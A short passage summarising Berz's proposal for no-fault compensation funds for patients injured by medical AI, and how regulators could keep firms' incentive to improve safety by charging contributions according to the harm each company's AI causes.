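Berz suggests that no-fault compensation might work better in some areas of medicine. A fund would pay injured patients without anyone having to prove negligence or a defect. This would fill the gap in compensation without blaming a doctor, but it would also weaken the threat of lawsuits, which gives companies a reason to fix their systems. A regulator could restore some of that incentive by making each company pay into the fund according to how much harm its AI does.
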